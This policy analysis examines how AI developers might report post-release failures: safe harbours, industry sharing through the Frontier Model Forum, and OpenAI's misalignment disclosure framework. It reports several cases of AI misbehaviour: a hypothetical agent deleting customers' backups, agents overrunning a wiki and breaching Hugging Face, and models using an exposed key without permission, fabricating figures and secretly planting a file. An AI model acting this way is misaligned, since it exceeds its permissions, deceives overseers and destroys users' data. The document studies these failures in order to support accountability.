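The legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis argues for separating reporting from liability under the EU's AI Act. The Act does not do this now, because the authorities that receive reports also enforce the rules. When national authorities set a fine, they can consider whether the company itself notified them of the violation, but the company cannot know before reporting whether this will lower its fine, or by how much.

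The Act does have a narrow safe harbour for "regulatory sandboxes", in which a company develops and tests an AI system under an authority's supervision, usually before release. Authorities cannot fine a company for breaking the Act if it follows the agreed plan and their guidance in good faith, but the company must still compensate anyone it harms. EU legislators could adapt this arrangement for reports after release, although supervision would be harder because the authority would not have watched the events.

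GovAI's proposal to test safe harbours in pilots is a cautious way to begin. A government could protect reports of near misses for two years, then check whether companies described causes in more detail than they do in ordinary reports. Near misses suit a pilot because they harm nobody, so the protection doesn't deprive any victim of compensation.

### The parts of a safe harbour

A safe harbour can protect the company, its employees or both. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, in which NASA receives confidential reports for the American aviation regulator, protects individuals such as pilots. Protecting only individuals would not be enough for AI, because the developer holds the session records and would pay any fines or damages. But if only the company were protected, it could read the two engineers' candid account and dismiss them. Both hub memos therefore call for protection against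 retaliation for employees who report credible dangers.

The law must also specify what the protection prevents. The four main options are very different, and a legislature can combine them.

| Protection | Effect in the backup case | What can still happen | Who can grant it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver of fines | The agency cannot fine the developer for the fault it reported | Customers can sue, and other agencies can act | An agency for its own fines; a legislature for all of them |
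| Immunity from lawsuits | Customers cannot recover their losses in court | Agencies and prosecutors can act | A legislature |
| Bar on use as evidence | Nobody can use the report against the developer in court | Opponents can prove the same facts from other sources | Usually a legislature |
| Exemption from public-records law | Journalists and rivals cannot obtain the report from the agency | A court can order the company or agency to produce it | A legislature |

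The state laws on frontier models offer only the exemption in the last row, which would keep the report out of the newspapers but would not by itself keep it out of a lawsuit.

A rule against using safety reports as evidence could exclude only the report itself, or also anything investigators found because they had read it, such as engineers' messages. The broader rule makes it safer to report candidly, but a company could abuse it by mentioning its most damaging documents in a report to keep them out of court.

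The conditions for protection determine what the public gets in return. A law could require the company to report before it learns that anyone is investigating, explain the cause, fix the fault, preserve its records and tell the people affected. Each condition also gives an opponent something to dispute later. A company can easily show that it met a 15-day deadline, but a court may have to decide whether it acted in good faith, so a safe harbour that depends mainly on good faith gives companies less reassurance.

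Most proposals would need to exclude deliberate crimes, false reports and companies that knowingly kept selling a dangerous product. It is harder to decide whether to protect reports of deaths and serious injuries. Few voters would accept a law that let a company escape punishment for a death by reporting it, yet other developers most need to know the causes of fatal failures. A legislature could split each report into a notice of the date, product and harm, which regulators and courts could use, and a protected analysis of the cause. This would also let a state keep reporting compulsory and still ask for candour.

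### A clause for the deleted backups

A safe harbour that covered the backup case might read as follows, with "the Institute" as the body that receives the reports:

> (1) A developer that reports a fault in a released AI system to the Institute within 15 days of discovering it, and before it knows of any outside investigation, shall pay no civil penalty for that fault. (2) No one may use the report as evidence against the developer or its employees. (3) The Institute shall not release the report under public-records law. Within 30 days it shall send other developers the cause and the fix without naming the company. (4) The developer must state what its staff knew, correct the report as it learns more, preserve all related records, and tell each affected customer what the agent deleted. (5) This protection does not apply if senior managers knew of the fault and kept the product on sale, if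 the developer knowingly gave false or incomplete information, or if the fault killed or seriously injured anyone. (6) Nothing here limits a customer's right to compensation or protects any document or fact that exists apart from the report.

The developer would keep its protection if only the two engineers had known about the deletions, but would lose it if they had told the head of the product and she had launched the agent anyway. Customers could still sue for their losses and demand the messages the engineers wrote during the agent's trial. They could not show the court the company's later explanation of why the engineers had dismissed the problem, which is the part rivals could learn the most from.

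Clause 5 could discourage full reporting when one of the customers is a hospital. The developer might report in good faith on day 10, then learn on day 40 that a patient was seriously injured because her doctors could not open her records. The report would then lose its protection after the company had already written down everything it knew. Lawyers who foresee this will advise companies to say less. Lawmakers could reduce the risk by keeping the bar on evidence if the company did not know about the injury when it reported, while still allowing a fine.

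### The voluntary channel of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for handling incidents with AI agents. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little supervision, but companies can also apply them to released products. Practices 8 to 10 cover reporting, according to National Law Review.

Under practice 8, a developer notifies everyone whose systems its agent compromised or exploited, even if they were not the final target. The developer gives their response teams timelines and transcripts, and shares lessons with the other companies involved in building, testing and hosting the model. Practice 9 covers voluntary reports to CAISSI and the NSA, which come after any reports the law requires. The voluntary reports should explain the agent's unsanctioned actions as well as the damage to a system.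 Practice 10 is to share information publicly when and where required.

A developer that followed practice 9 after the deletions would explain to two federal agencies why its agent had acted outside its task. That explanation would be much more useful for learning from the incident than anything the state laws require. But the review's account mentions no immunity, no bar on using the explanation as evidence and no promise of confidentiality. The document also does not address privilege. The agencies could not have offered complete protection anyway, because a voluntary document cannot stop a customer from suing or bind a state attorney general.

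The guidance may even increase a company's legal risk. National Law Review predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for whether a developer behaved reasonably, and that the new definitions will influence contracts, insurance questionnaires and requests for evidence in lawsuits. A customer's lawyer could ask why the company had not followed practice 8. The guidance also recommends that developers preserve records such as an agent's reasoning and the actions that safeguards rejected, which would help both investigators and plaintiffs. A company could therefore face legal risk whether or not it reports.

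### Whom would the White House relieve?

On 12 November 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force discussed limiting legal consequences to encourage companies to report. Accounts differ on which companies it had in mind.

Task force members discussed ways for critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, to disclose weaknesses and attacks "without fear of legal consequences", according to an administration statement cited by CNA. The statement covered national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents separately. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) also describes the discussions as concerning reporting by critical sectors. In *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, Geller writes that the task force is encouraging regulators not to act against companies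 whose defences AI has overwhelmed. He quotes a description of organisations that until recently had "reasonable protections in place", which refers to the victims of an attack, not the developer of the model used in it.

The other version comes from Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic article relaying a Bloomberg report. An unnamed official told Bloomberg that the task force had asked agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension. According to the article, this was meant to encourage AI companies to report serious security incidents.

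The relief was most likely meant for companies that suffer attacks. Two of the accounts quote or cite official wording that fits this reading, while the third relies on an anonymous official and was reported second-hand in Arabic. The 12-month limit may still be accurate, since it fits either version. If the relief works as Geller describes, it could protect Hugging Face from penalties for weak security after an attack like the one it suffered, but it would not protect OpenAI.

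This reading also fits better with what the task force said in October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force warned AI labs it would not tolerate a failure to take responsibility. Its head, Jay Clayton, said of products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He also said that the task force was considering mandatory reporting for developers. Shorouk News describes the November meeting as a shift from threats to incentives, but if only the victims of attacks get relief, there was no such shift for developers.

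In either version, the task force can only make recommendations. Regulators would have to decide whether to refrain from penalizing companies, and even if they did, private lawsuits and state enforcement could go ahead. The developer in the backup case would gain nothing from relief for attacked companies, because its agent caused the losses without any attacker. Even the existing federal law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats is due to expire in December 2026.

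### Does protection shield wrongdoing?

Critics can object that a safe harbour lets a company avoid punishment by filing a report. The developer earns money from releasing its agent early, customers lose their files, and a confidential report then protects the company from a fine and hides the evidence. If companies expect this, they may spend less on preventing faults. The objection is very strong against full immunity from lawsuits, because there is little reason for 750 customers to bear their own losses so that the industry can learn.

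A narrower waiver avoids much of this problem by sparing the developer a fine but leaving it liable for compensation, as in an EU sandbox. Compensation also keeps some of the pressure on the company to prevent faults, although small losses may put little pressure on a large developer. If each customer lost $400 worth of work, the total would be $300,000, but few people would hire a lawyer to recover $400, so a waiver of fines could remove most of the financial consequences. Lawmakers could make automatic compensation a condition of the waiver so that customers would not have to sue.

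Excluding the worst conduct from protection works only if someone finds out about it, and a company that knowingly sold a dangerous agent will not volunteer that fact. The body that receives reports would need the power to check some of them against the company's records, or at least to hear from employees who know that a report is false.

Supporters also point out that barring use of the report leaves the underlying facts available from other sources. A customer's lawyer could still question the engineers and demand the session records. This argument is weaker for AI than for a car crash, where the driver knows that something went wrong and can have the wreck examined. A customer who finds a folder empty may blame her own staff or a failing disk. If the developer routinely deletes old logs, the proof may be gone before she thinks of suing.

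The duties to notify customers and preserve records matter more to victims than any of the exclusions. Most current rules let a developer say nothing to the government and very little to its customers, so a safe harbour that included both duties would often leave customers better off than they are now. The critics would be largely right about a safe harbour that lacked them.

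## The case for sharing among developers through an industry body

Engineers at rival companies can act on news of a fault faster than any regulator, because they can check their own product for it and fix it. Supporters of an industry body want developers to share findings with each other directly and in confidence, separately from their reports to government. The main channel for this is the Frontier Model Forum, whose six members agreed in March 2025 to share information about a narrow set of severe risks. The text of the agreement is not public, but it probably leaves out ordinary product failures such as the deleted backups.

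### Why tell a rival first

If the developer explains the deletions to engineers at its four rivals, they can fill the disk of a test computer, run their own agents on it and see within hours whether any files disappear. An official given the same explanation would need to find someone to run that test and then persuade the rivals to change their products.

Engineers can also ask each other questions that no reporting form covers, such as which fixes failed. The developer might first have instructed the agent never to delete backups, and the agent might then have begun moving them to a temporary folder that the computer empties every night. A rival that hears about the failed fix can avoid repeating it. The developer has little reason to describe the failed fix in a legal notice, and customers would find it alarming in a public one.

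Some findings are also too dangerous to publish because attackers could use them. If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, telling only the other developers would give them time to block it.

The Frontier Model Forum names regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage and legal liability as the fears that most quickly destroy the value of sharing. An industry body removes the fear of penalties as long as nothing passes to a regulator, because rivals cannot fine each other. Its rules can also limit what competitors do with the information. It does much less to reduce the risk of liability. A court can order a rival, or the body itself, to hand over what it received, and a company that shows its lawyers' analysis to a rival usually gives up legal privilege, just as it would by showing it to an agency.

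### The agreement of March 2025

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. All six signed the agreement, which is voluntary. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information:

- vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended functionality, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data;
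- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including who is behind them and how they work; and
- capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

The deletions arguably fit the first category, because an agent that destroys backups does not function as intended. But all the examples in that category involve someone trying to defeat a safeguard, and the Forum describes the agreement as a way to manage risks to national security and public safety. A developer could reasonably conclude that the lesson about full disks falls outside the agreement.

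The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. The Forum's brief lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security, such as testing models, improving safeguards and creating training data to fix a known safety gap. If the agreement did cover the deletions, a rival could train its agent on examples of full disks so that it learned to leave backups alone, but could not use the same information to make the agent finish tasks faster. This limit is hard to enforce, because an engineer who learns how a competitor trains its agents cannot forget it when she returns to other work.

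In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that the Forum had also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test data on "dual-use" prompts, which are questions that either a researcher or an attacker might ask. By May the Forum was crediting the exchange with concrete improvements at member companies.

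Sharing collections of jailbreaks is good evidence that companies will give each other material they would not publish, but much weaker evidence that the exchange has prevented harm. The Forum has not described any specific improvement, or said how many findings members shared, which companies contributed or how long they waited before sharing. Without the text, outsiders cannot check whether a member must share anything, whether it may pass a rival's finding to a government, or what happens if it misuses a finding.

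### Attempts to copy models

In 2026, according to press reports, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum to share information about attempts to copy their models. The usual method is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often distil their own models, but a competitor can distil them without permission by sending a huge number of queries. If the copier spreads the queries across hundreds of accounts at three companies, each company may see only ordinary customers. By comparing the timing and wording of the queries, the companies could discover that they come from one operator.

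The Forum's executive director presented this as a safety problem in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), delivered to a US House subcommittee in June. He argued that distillation transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards, and that anyone can misuse the copy if its maker releases it openly. The concern is reasonable, but copying also costs developers sales. Their cooperation against it shows that rivals can share information about a common threat, but gives little indication of whether they would admit their own mistakes to each other.

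### The model from cybersecurity

The Forum's arrangement resembles the Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs) that banks, hospitals, energy companies and other industries use to warn each other of cyberattacks. A 1998 directive from President Clinton encouraged industries to create them, and the financial sector's centre opened the following year. Companies join their sector's centre, usually for a fee, and agree to keep what they receive confidential.

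When a bank discovers a new attack, its security staff send the centre the technical signs, such as the attacker's internet address or a fingerprint of the malicious file. The centre's analysts check the report, remove the bank's name if it wants to stay anonymous, and alert the other members. Many members' systems can load the signs automatically and block the attack within minutes. The centre also exchanges warnings with government agencies, which may know about attacks that no company has seen.

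Most centres mark each message with a colour from the Traffic Light Protocol. Red information is only for the people who receive it directly. Recipients may pass amber information to colleagues and clients who need it, or only to colleagues if the sender adds "strict". They may share green information with their wider professional community, and anyone may publish information marked "clear". In the backup case, the developer could use red for its training details, amber-strict for the cause and the failed fix, and clear for advice on what customers should switch off. The colours are not legally binding, so they work only if members expect to lose the others' trust by ignoring them.

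AI developers cannot copy every part of this system. A bank can block an internet address without knowing which other bank reported it, but a rival developer may need to know a good deal about how the reporting developer's agent works to understand the full-disk lesson. Anonymity is also harder to maintain because the financial centre has thousands of members and the Forum has six, whose engineers could often guess whose agent had failed.

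Meserole advised Congress to make existing channels work for frontier AI instead of building new institutions. He has an interest in that advice because his organisation runs one of those channels. But trust between companies does take years to build.

### What the 2015 Act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives American companies legal protection when they share "cyber threat indicators", which are technical details of attacks and weaknesses, and defensive measures against them. As Riley, in *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law*, explains, it covers sharing between companies as well as with the federal government. Its main protections are:

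- **Liability.** Nobody can sue a company for sharing the information, provided that it follows the Act's rules, including removing personal details unrelated to the threat. Customers can still sue over the failure itself.
- **Antitrust.** Competitors may exchange the information for cybersecurity purposes, but the Act does not let them fix prices or divide up a market.
- **Public records.** Journalists and rivals cannot use federal or state records laws to obtain what a company gave the government.
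- **Secrets.** Giving the information to the federal government does not waive trade-secret protection or legal privilege.

Officials also may not use the information to take enforcement action against a company's lawful activities. Supporters of a safe harbour want similar protection for AI safety reports, but the Act covers cybersecurity threats, and many AI safety findings do not involve them.

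| Finding | Does the Act cover it? |
|---|---|
| An attacker tries to steal a model's weights | Yes |
| An instruction hidden in a web page makes the agent delete backups | Probably, because an outsider is using the agent to damage data |
| A competitor copies a model through hundreds of accounts | Unclear, because the Act excludes conduct that only breaks consumer terms of service |
| A jailbreak makes a model give advice on a biological weapon | Probably not, because nobody attacks a computer system |
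| The agent deletes backups because the disk is full | Probably not, because there is no attacker and no security control to defeat |

The Act therefore protects sharing information about almost the opposite set of events from the "control incidents" in the October guidance, which exclude anything an attacker directed. A developer that shared the lesson about the full disk with its rivals would probably have to rely on ordinary contract and antitrust law.

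Even the protection for sharing cyber threat information may soon end. The Act was originally due to expire in September 2025, and Congress has let it lapse twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). A temporary funding bill extended it to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). As of 23 November, Congress had not extended it further. If it lapses again, companies can still share information, but new exchanges will lack the Act's protections.

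The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035, and 35 business associations wrote to Congress in November in support of the extension. The Senate has not begun debating its own version, after a vote to start debate failed by 50 to 46 in July, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Senator Rand Paul, chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, wants any long renewal to include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The House bill would add a definition of AI and rules on using AI for cyber defence, but neither addition would clearly make the Act cover an agent's own mistakes.

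### A standards authority without government

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, proposed a US-backed standards body for frontier AI. It could be a partnership with government or a self-regulatory organisation like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began holding working-group meetings that month, according to etnet's *Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026).

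In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to launch the group without government oversight, and hoped to do so by early 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order did not win enough support within the administration.

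FINRA, to which the plan has been compared, has legal backing that the plan lacks. Almost all American brokers that deal with the public must by law belong to FINRA, which can fine them or expel them from the business, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The three AI companies have not explained what powers their Authority would have, and no law would require anyone to join. Its incident standard could still be valuable if it required members to tell each other about failures like the deletions, which the Forum's agreement probably does not require. It is unclear from published accounts of the plan whether members would report to each other, to the Authority or to the public.

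Meta has refused to take part in this kind of coordination. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, believes each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also publicly opposed the White House plan, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. But Meta still belongs to the Forum and signed its agreement. On 29 September it signed a voluntary White House accord whose signatories promise to meet regularly to develop safety standards and best practices, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. Meta therefore seems to object to a body with authority over its products, not to exchanging information.

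In late September the Authority was still a plan, with no chief executive or membership rules. Hassabis had stepped down from running Google's AI work in August, and says he will devote more time to policy. On 4 December he backed voluntary accountability principles at a Buckingham Palace reception, but they are not meant to shape regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

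### Linking developers with essential services

The US government set up a different kind of group in July 2026, following an executive order in June. It brings leading AI developers together with companies that run essential services, such as banks, hospitals and energy networks. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes its purpose as sharing information about software weaknesses that advanced AI systems discover, and avoiding duplicated work. If a model finds a flaw in software that hospitals use, the group should help the hospitals learn of it before attackers exploit it.

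The group includes developers of open-source models, though the White House did not name them, so it is broader than the Forum in that respect. But it deals with flaws that AI finds in other people's software, so a hospital would not necessarily learn through it that a coding agent was deleting its backups.

### Antitrust law and trade secrets

Competitors that meet in private risk breaking antitrust law, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Explaining to each other why an agent deleted files is unlikely to break it, because doing so makes products safer and leaves each company free to compete. The risk would be much greater if the five developers agreed to stop selling unsupervised agents until March, even for good safety reasons, or discussed prices and launch dates. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of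 cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, but their statement did not address AI safety.

The industry disagrees about how serious the problem is. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company saw no need for an antitrust waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Meserole, by contrast, asked Congress to clarify what companies may share, especially about distillation, under antitrust and export-control law. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. A person familiar with the proposal told Bloomberg that legislators had added it to the annual defence bill, which also contains the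 pending extension of the 2015 Act.

An exemption for "loss of control" might cover an agent that deletes files outside its task, depending on how the final text defines the phrase. The exemption would help developers more than renewing the 2015 Act, which protects them mainly when they have an attacker to report.

Trade secret law also complicates sharing, because a company keeps legal protection for a secret only if it takes reasonable steps to guard it. It therefore needs a confidentiality agreement before it explains its training methods to a rival. The Forum uses such protections, but companies still have a commercial reason to keep valuable training methods private.

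### Who is left out?

The Forum's six members do not include xAI, any Chinese developer or any small company. When it launched, the Forum required members to develop frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and contribute to joint projects, according to Access Partnership's *Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic launch industry body for advanced AI*. A small company that builds its product on a member's model may receive the fix for the full-disk fault from its supplier, but one that trains its own coding agent would have to discover the fault itself.

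Exclusion especially harms developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These developers cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded, so they need to hear about a fault before release.

The Forum replies that a narrow group keeps the exchange useful and trusted, and it plans to try sharing with other frontier companies. Expanding slowly makes sense for security, because each new company that receives a jailbreak collection is another place someone could steal it from. That concern does not apply to the full-disk lesson. The Forum could send causes and fixes to a much wider group and restrict only the material that would help an attacker.

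This objection is more serious for the planned Authority. 李 reports that Meta and many open-weight developers would probably be outside its first round of assessments, but might come under its standards later if their models became capable enough. Some in the industry fear this would create a barrier to entry. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a hostile commentary, argues that large developers already have the safety teams and auditors such rules require, while smaller competitors would have to pay for them. It adds that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has described the companies' safety campaign as a strategy to lock out competitors. The criticism applies better to compulsory audits than to sharing lessons, which would save a small company money.

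### What regulators would not hear

In slides for a NIST workshop in May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum said that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting". So all five developers in the backup case could learn that their agents shared a fault, and fix it, without any official knowing that thousands of customers had lost files, and those customers might never find out either.

The Forum's defence is that companies would share less if speaking to a rival could trigger a legal duty. Members must also obey the reporting laws whatever they tell each other, and many developers have voluntary channels to the government's testing institute. This defence is good for near misses, where there is no victim to notify, but less convincing for actual losses, because the reporting laws mostly do not cover those losses.

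As a compromise, the Forum could draw on the cybersecurity centres' example and tell the testing institute that several members had found the same fault, how serious it was and whether they had fixed it, without naming the members. The Forum has said that it is exploring ways to share information with governments. According to Constantin, the White House's Super Intelligence Force was working in November on national standards for developers to share cybersecurity information. Meserole wants the government to first clarify when the public could obtain information that companies had volunteered.

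### Do companies share only what suits them?

The Forum's categories mostly cover attacks on a company's models and what those models could do if misused. A company can share a jailbreak without much embarrassment, because jailbreaks affect every developer. Telling its rivals that two of its engineers had seen the agent delete files and launched it anyway would be harder. Members can also be tempted to learn from others' findings while sharing few of their own.

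Nonprofit groups that sued five AI companies in November argue that no industry has the right to "self-regulate the development of such dangerous products", according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. 李 relays a milder warning about the planned Authority from a person who had worked with the Forum, who said that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new institution to answer public concern without solving the problem.

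The companies reply that waiting for government would leave nothing in place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supports federal safety requirements but argues that the leading developers must set up a standards body even if the federal government does not help, according to etnet. Lehane points to airlines, which have long cooperated on safety while competing for passengers. These are good reasons to let companies share, but they do not address the objection that companies will choose what to share. The Forum could partly address that objection without revealing secrets by publishing how many findings members shared in each category, how long they took to share them and how many led another member to change its product.

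## The case for public disclosure and reports by outsiders and employees

When a developer publishes a finding, every rival, regulator and customer can read it on the same day. Supporters of public disclosure also want outside researchers and employees to be able to report failures, so that a company can't hide a failure by saying nothing. In September 2026 OpenAI promised regular public reports on its models' misbehaviour, but its own staff decide which cases to publish. Outsiders and employees still have weaker channels for reporting AI failures than security researchers have for reporting flaws in ordinary software.

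### What publication adds

Public disclosure reaches people whom the other channels leave out. A state agency could wait a year before summarising a lesson, and the Frontier Model Forum has only six members. If the developer published the cause of the deleted backups on its website, a start-up with its own coding agent could fill a test computer's disk that afternoon to check for the same fault. A customer who had blamed her staff for an empty folder would learn the actual cause.

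Publication also lets people check the company's account. An outside researcher could repeat the full-disk test on the repaired agent and see whether the fix works. OpenAI has accepted the general point, writing in a post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* that decisions about AI development need evidence that outsiders can examine.

Outsiders can also publish what a company has kept to itself. In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). They rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI itself was running the agents. The next day, it admitted that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a disclosure framework, which it published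 11 days later. In July, Hugging Face had announced that an AI agent had breached its systems. Five days after that announcement, OpenAI said that its own agents were responsible, according to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). The attack happened during an internal test.

In both cases the outsiders had their own evidence. Outsiders would have much more trouble in the case of the deleted backups, because only the developer can see the pattern.

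### OpenAI's disclosure framework

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* together with six reports. The company defines misalignment broadly, as behaviour that does not fit a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Before the framework, it had often waited to combine several cases in one report or had added them to the document that accompanies a new model, a practice it called "ad hoc".

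The process has four steps:

1. An employee flags a case. Anyone at the company can do this and can ask for publication.
2. Safety and alignment teams investigate what happened, what they still don't know, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish it.
3. They place the case on one of three tracks.
4. If they decide to publish, the report describes the event, any harm, how OpenAI discovered it and what the company will do next. OpenAI may publish before it has fully fixed the behaviour.

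The tracks and their targets come from Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*.

| Track | Type of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Large investigation | Complex; may require notice to third parties or a wider safety review | None |

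If the developer of the coding agent used the same framework, its investigators would probably choose the third track, which has no deadline, once they saw that 750 customers had lost files. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) says that this track is particularly for cases involving third parties, and that OpenAI would have put the Hugging Face attack there. The targets therefore apply mainly to cases that hurt nobody outside the company, and a developer can indefinitely delay reporting the failures that the public most needs to hear about.

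OpenAI's staff also decide whether to publish at all, and their decision on the wiki posts shows how this can go wrong. The company said it had not disclosed the posts because they were not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. Even if both reasons are true, the wiki's owner would still have wanted to know about the posts.

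At least four of the first six reports concern unreleased models or a model in training, so they are not post-release findings. In one, a research model inserted unrelated instructions into 27 summaries of its own work. In another, a model looking for a county's earnings figures used someone's exposed access key without permission. When it couldn't find the figures, it made them up. According to the dates in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI discovered the altered summaries 38 days before it disclosed them and the unauthorized use of the key 114 days before. A third model secretly uploaded a file so that it could cite the file as a source. This apparently happened in October 2025, almost a year before the public heard of it.

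Those delays predate the targets. It is unclear whether OpenAI has met the targets since, and outsiders could only partly check, because the slow track has no deadline and they cannot see unpublished cases. OpenAI also warns that the reports describe individual instances and do not show how often such behaviour occurs. A rival reading about the 27 summaries cannot tell whether they came from a thousand tasks or a million, which makes it hard to judge how urgently to look for the same fault.

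Legislators could take some of these decisions away from the company by listing the behaviour it must report. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers attempts by a model to deceive its evaluators or operators, evade human oversight or gain unauthorised access to tools. It excludes behaviour that appears only in a test designed to provoke it, unless the behaviour indicates what the model would do once deployed. The access-key case would probably fit that wording. But a duty to report to the government would not by itself make the report public.

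### What other developers do

The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, like OpenAI, disclosed such incidents months after the fact. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (November 2025), a comparison of developers' commitments, found no framework at Anthropic for reporting serious incidents. It did find a voluntary promise to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protection than the second level of the company's safety scale. The comparison predates California's requirement, in force since January 2026, that large developers publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, though not the incidents themselves.

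OpenAI says no industry-wide standard exists for disclosing misalignment, and it plans to write more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the company had already signed the EU's Code of Practice, which has reporting deadlines. The objection is only partly fair, because a developer can meet those deadlines by reporting only to officials.

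### How software flaws become public

Software companies have a more settled process, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A researcher who finds a security flaw reports it privately to the company. The company confirms the flaw and prepares a fix, and the two sides agree on a publication date. Many researchers allow 90 days, a limit that Google's Project Zero team popularized. When the flaw becomes public, it usually gets a number in a shared catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that technicians can match the warning to the programs they run.

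The process works because the researcher is free to publish at the deadline. If a company ignores her report, the flaw will become public anyway, without a fix ready. OpenAI's framework has no equivalent, since OpenAI both sets its targets and decides whether a case meets them.

OpenAI already takes part in the process for disclosing software flaws. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, staff who find a flaw in another company's product should prefer private channels and, by default, avoid public bug trackers. For flaws in its own products, OpenAI has a policy on assigning CVE numbers and aims to acknowledge outside reports within three business days. But that policy excludes jailbreaks, false answers and other faults in a model's behaviour, which have separate reporting channels. If an agent deleted customers' backups on its own initiative, the fault probably could not get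 a CVE number, though a bug that let a stranger delete them could. Without a CVE number, the customers' technicians would have no shared name under which to look up the fault.

### Flaw reports for AI systems

Flaw disclosure here means that someone outside the developer reports a weakness in a released system, and it includes the process for handling that report. Longpre and colleagues adapt the software industry's disclosure process to AI in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They propose a standard flaw report, legal terms that protect good-faith researchers, bounties for flaws, and a central organisation that sorts reports and coordinates between the parties, as summarised in Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025).

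The disclosure process needs to change for AI because AI failures differ from ordinary bugs. A software flaw normally appears every time someone repeats the same steps, whereas an agent might delete backups only one time in ten when a disk is full. A useful report therefore has to include the product version, the instructions, the settings and how many attempts failed. A customer who found this fault would naturally report it to the company that sold her the agent. A coordination centre could also send the report to the company's four rivals, without waiting for the company to agree.

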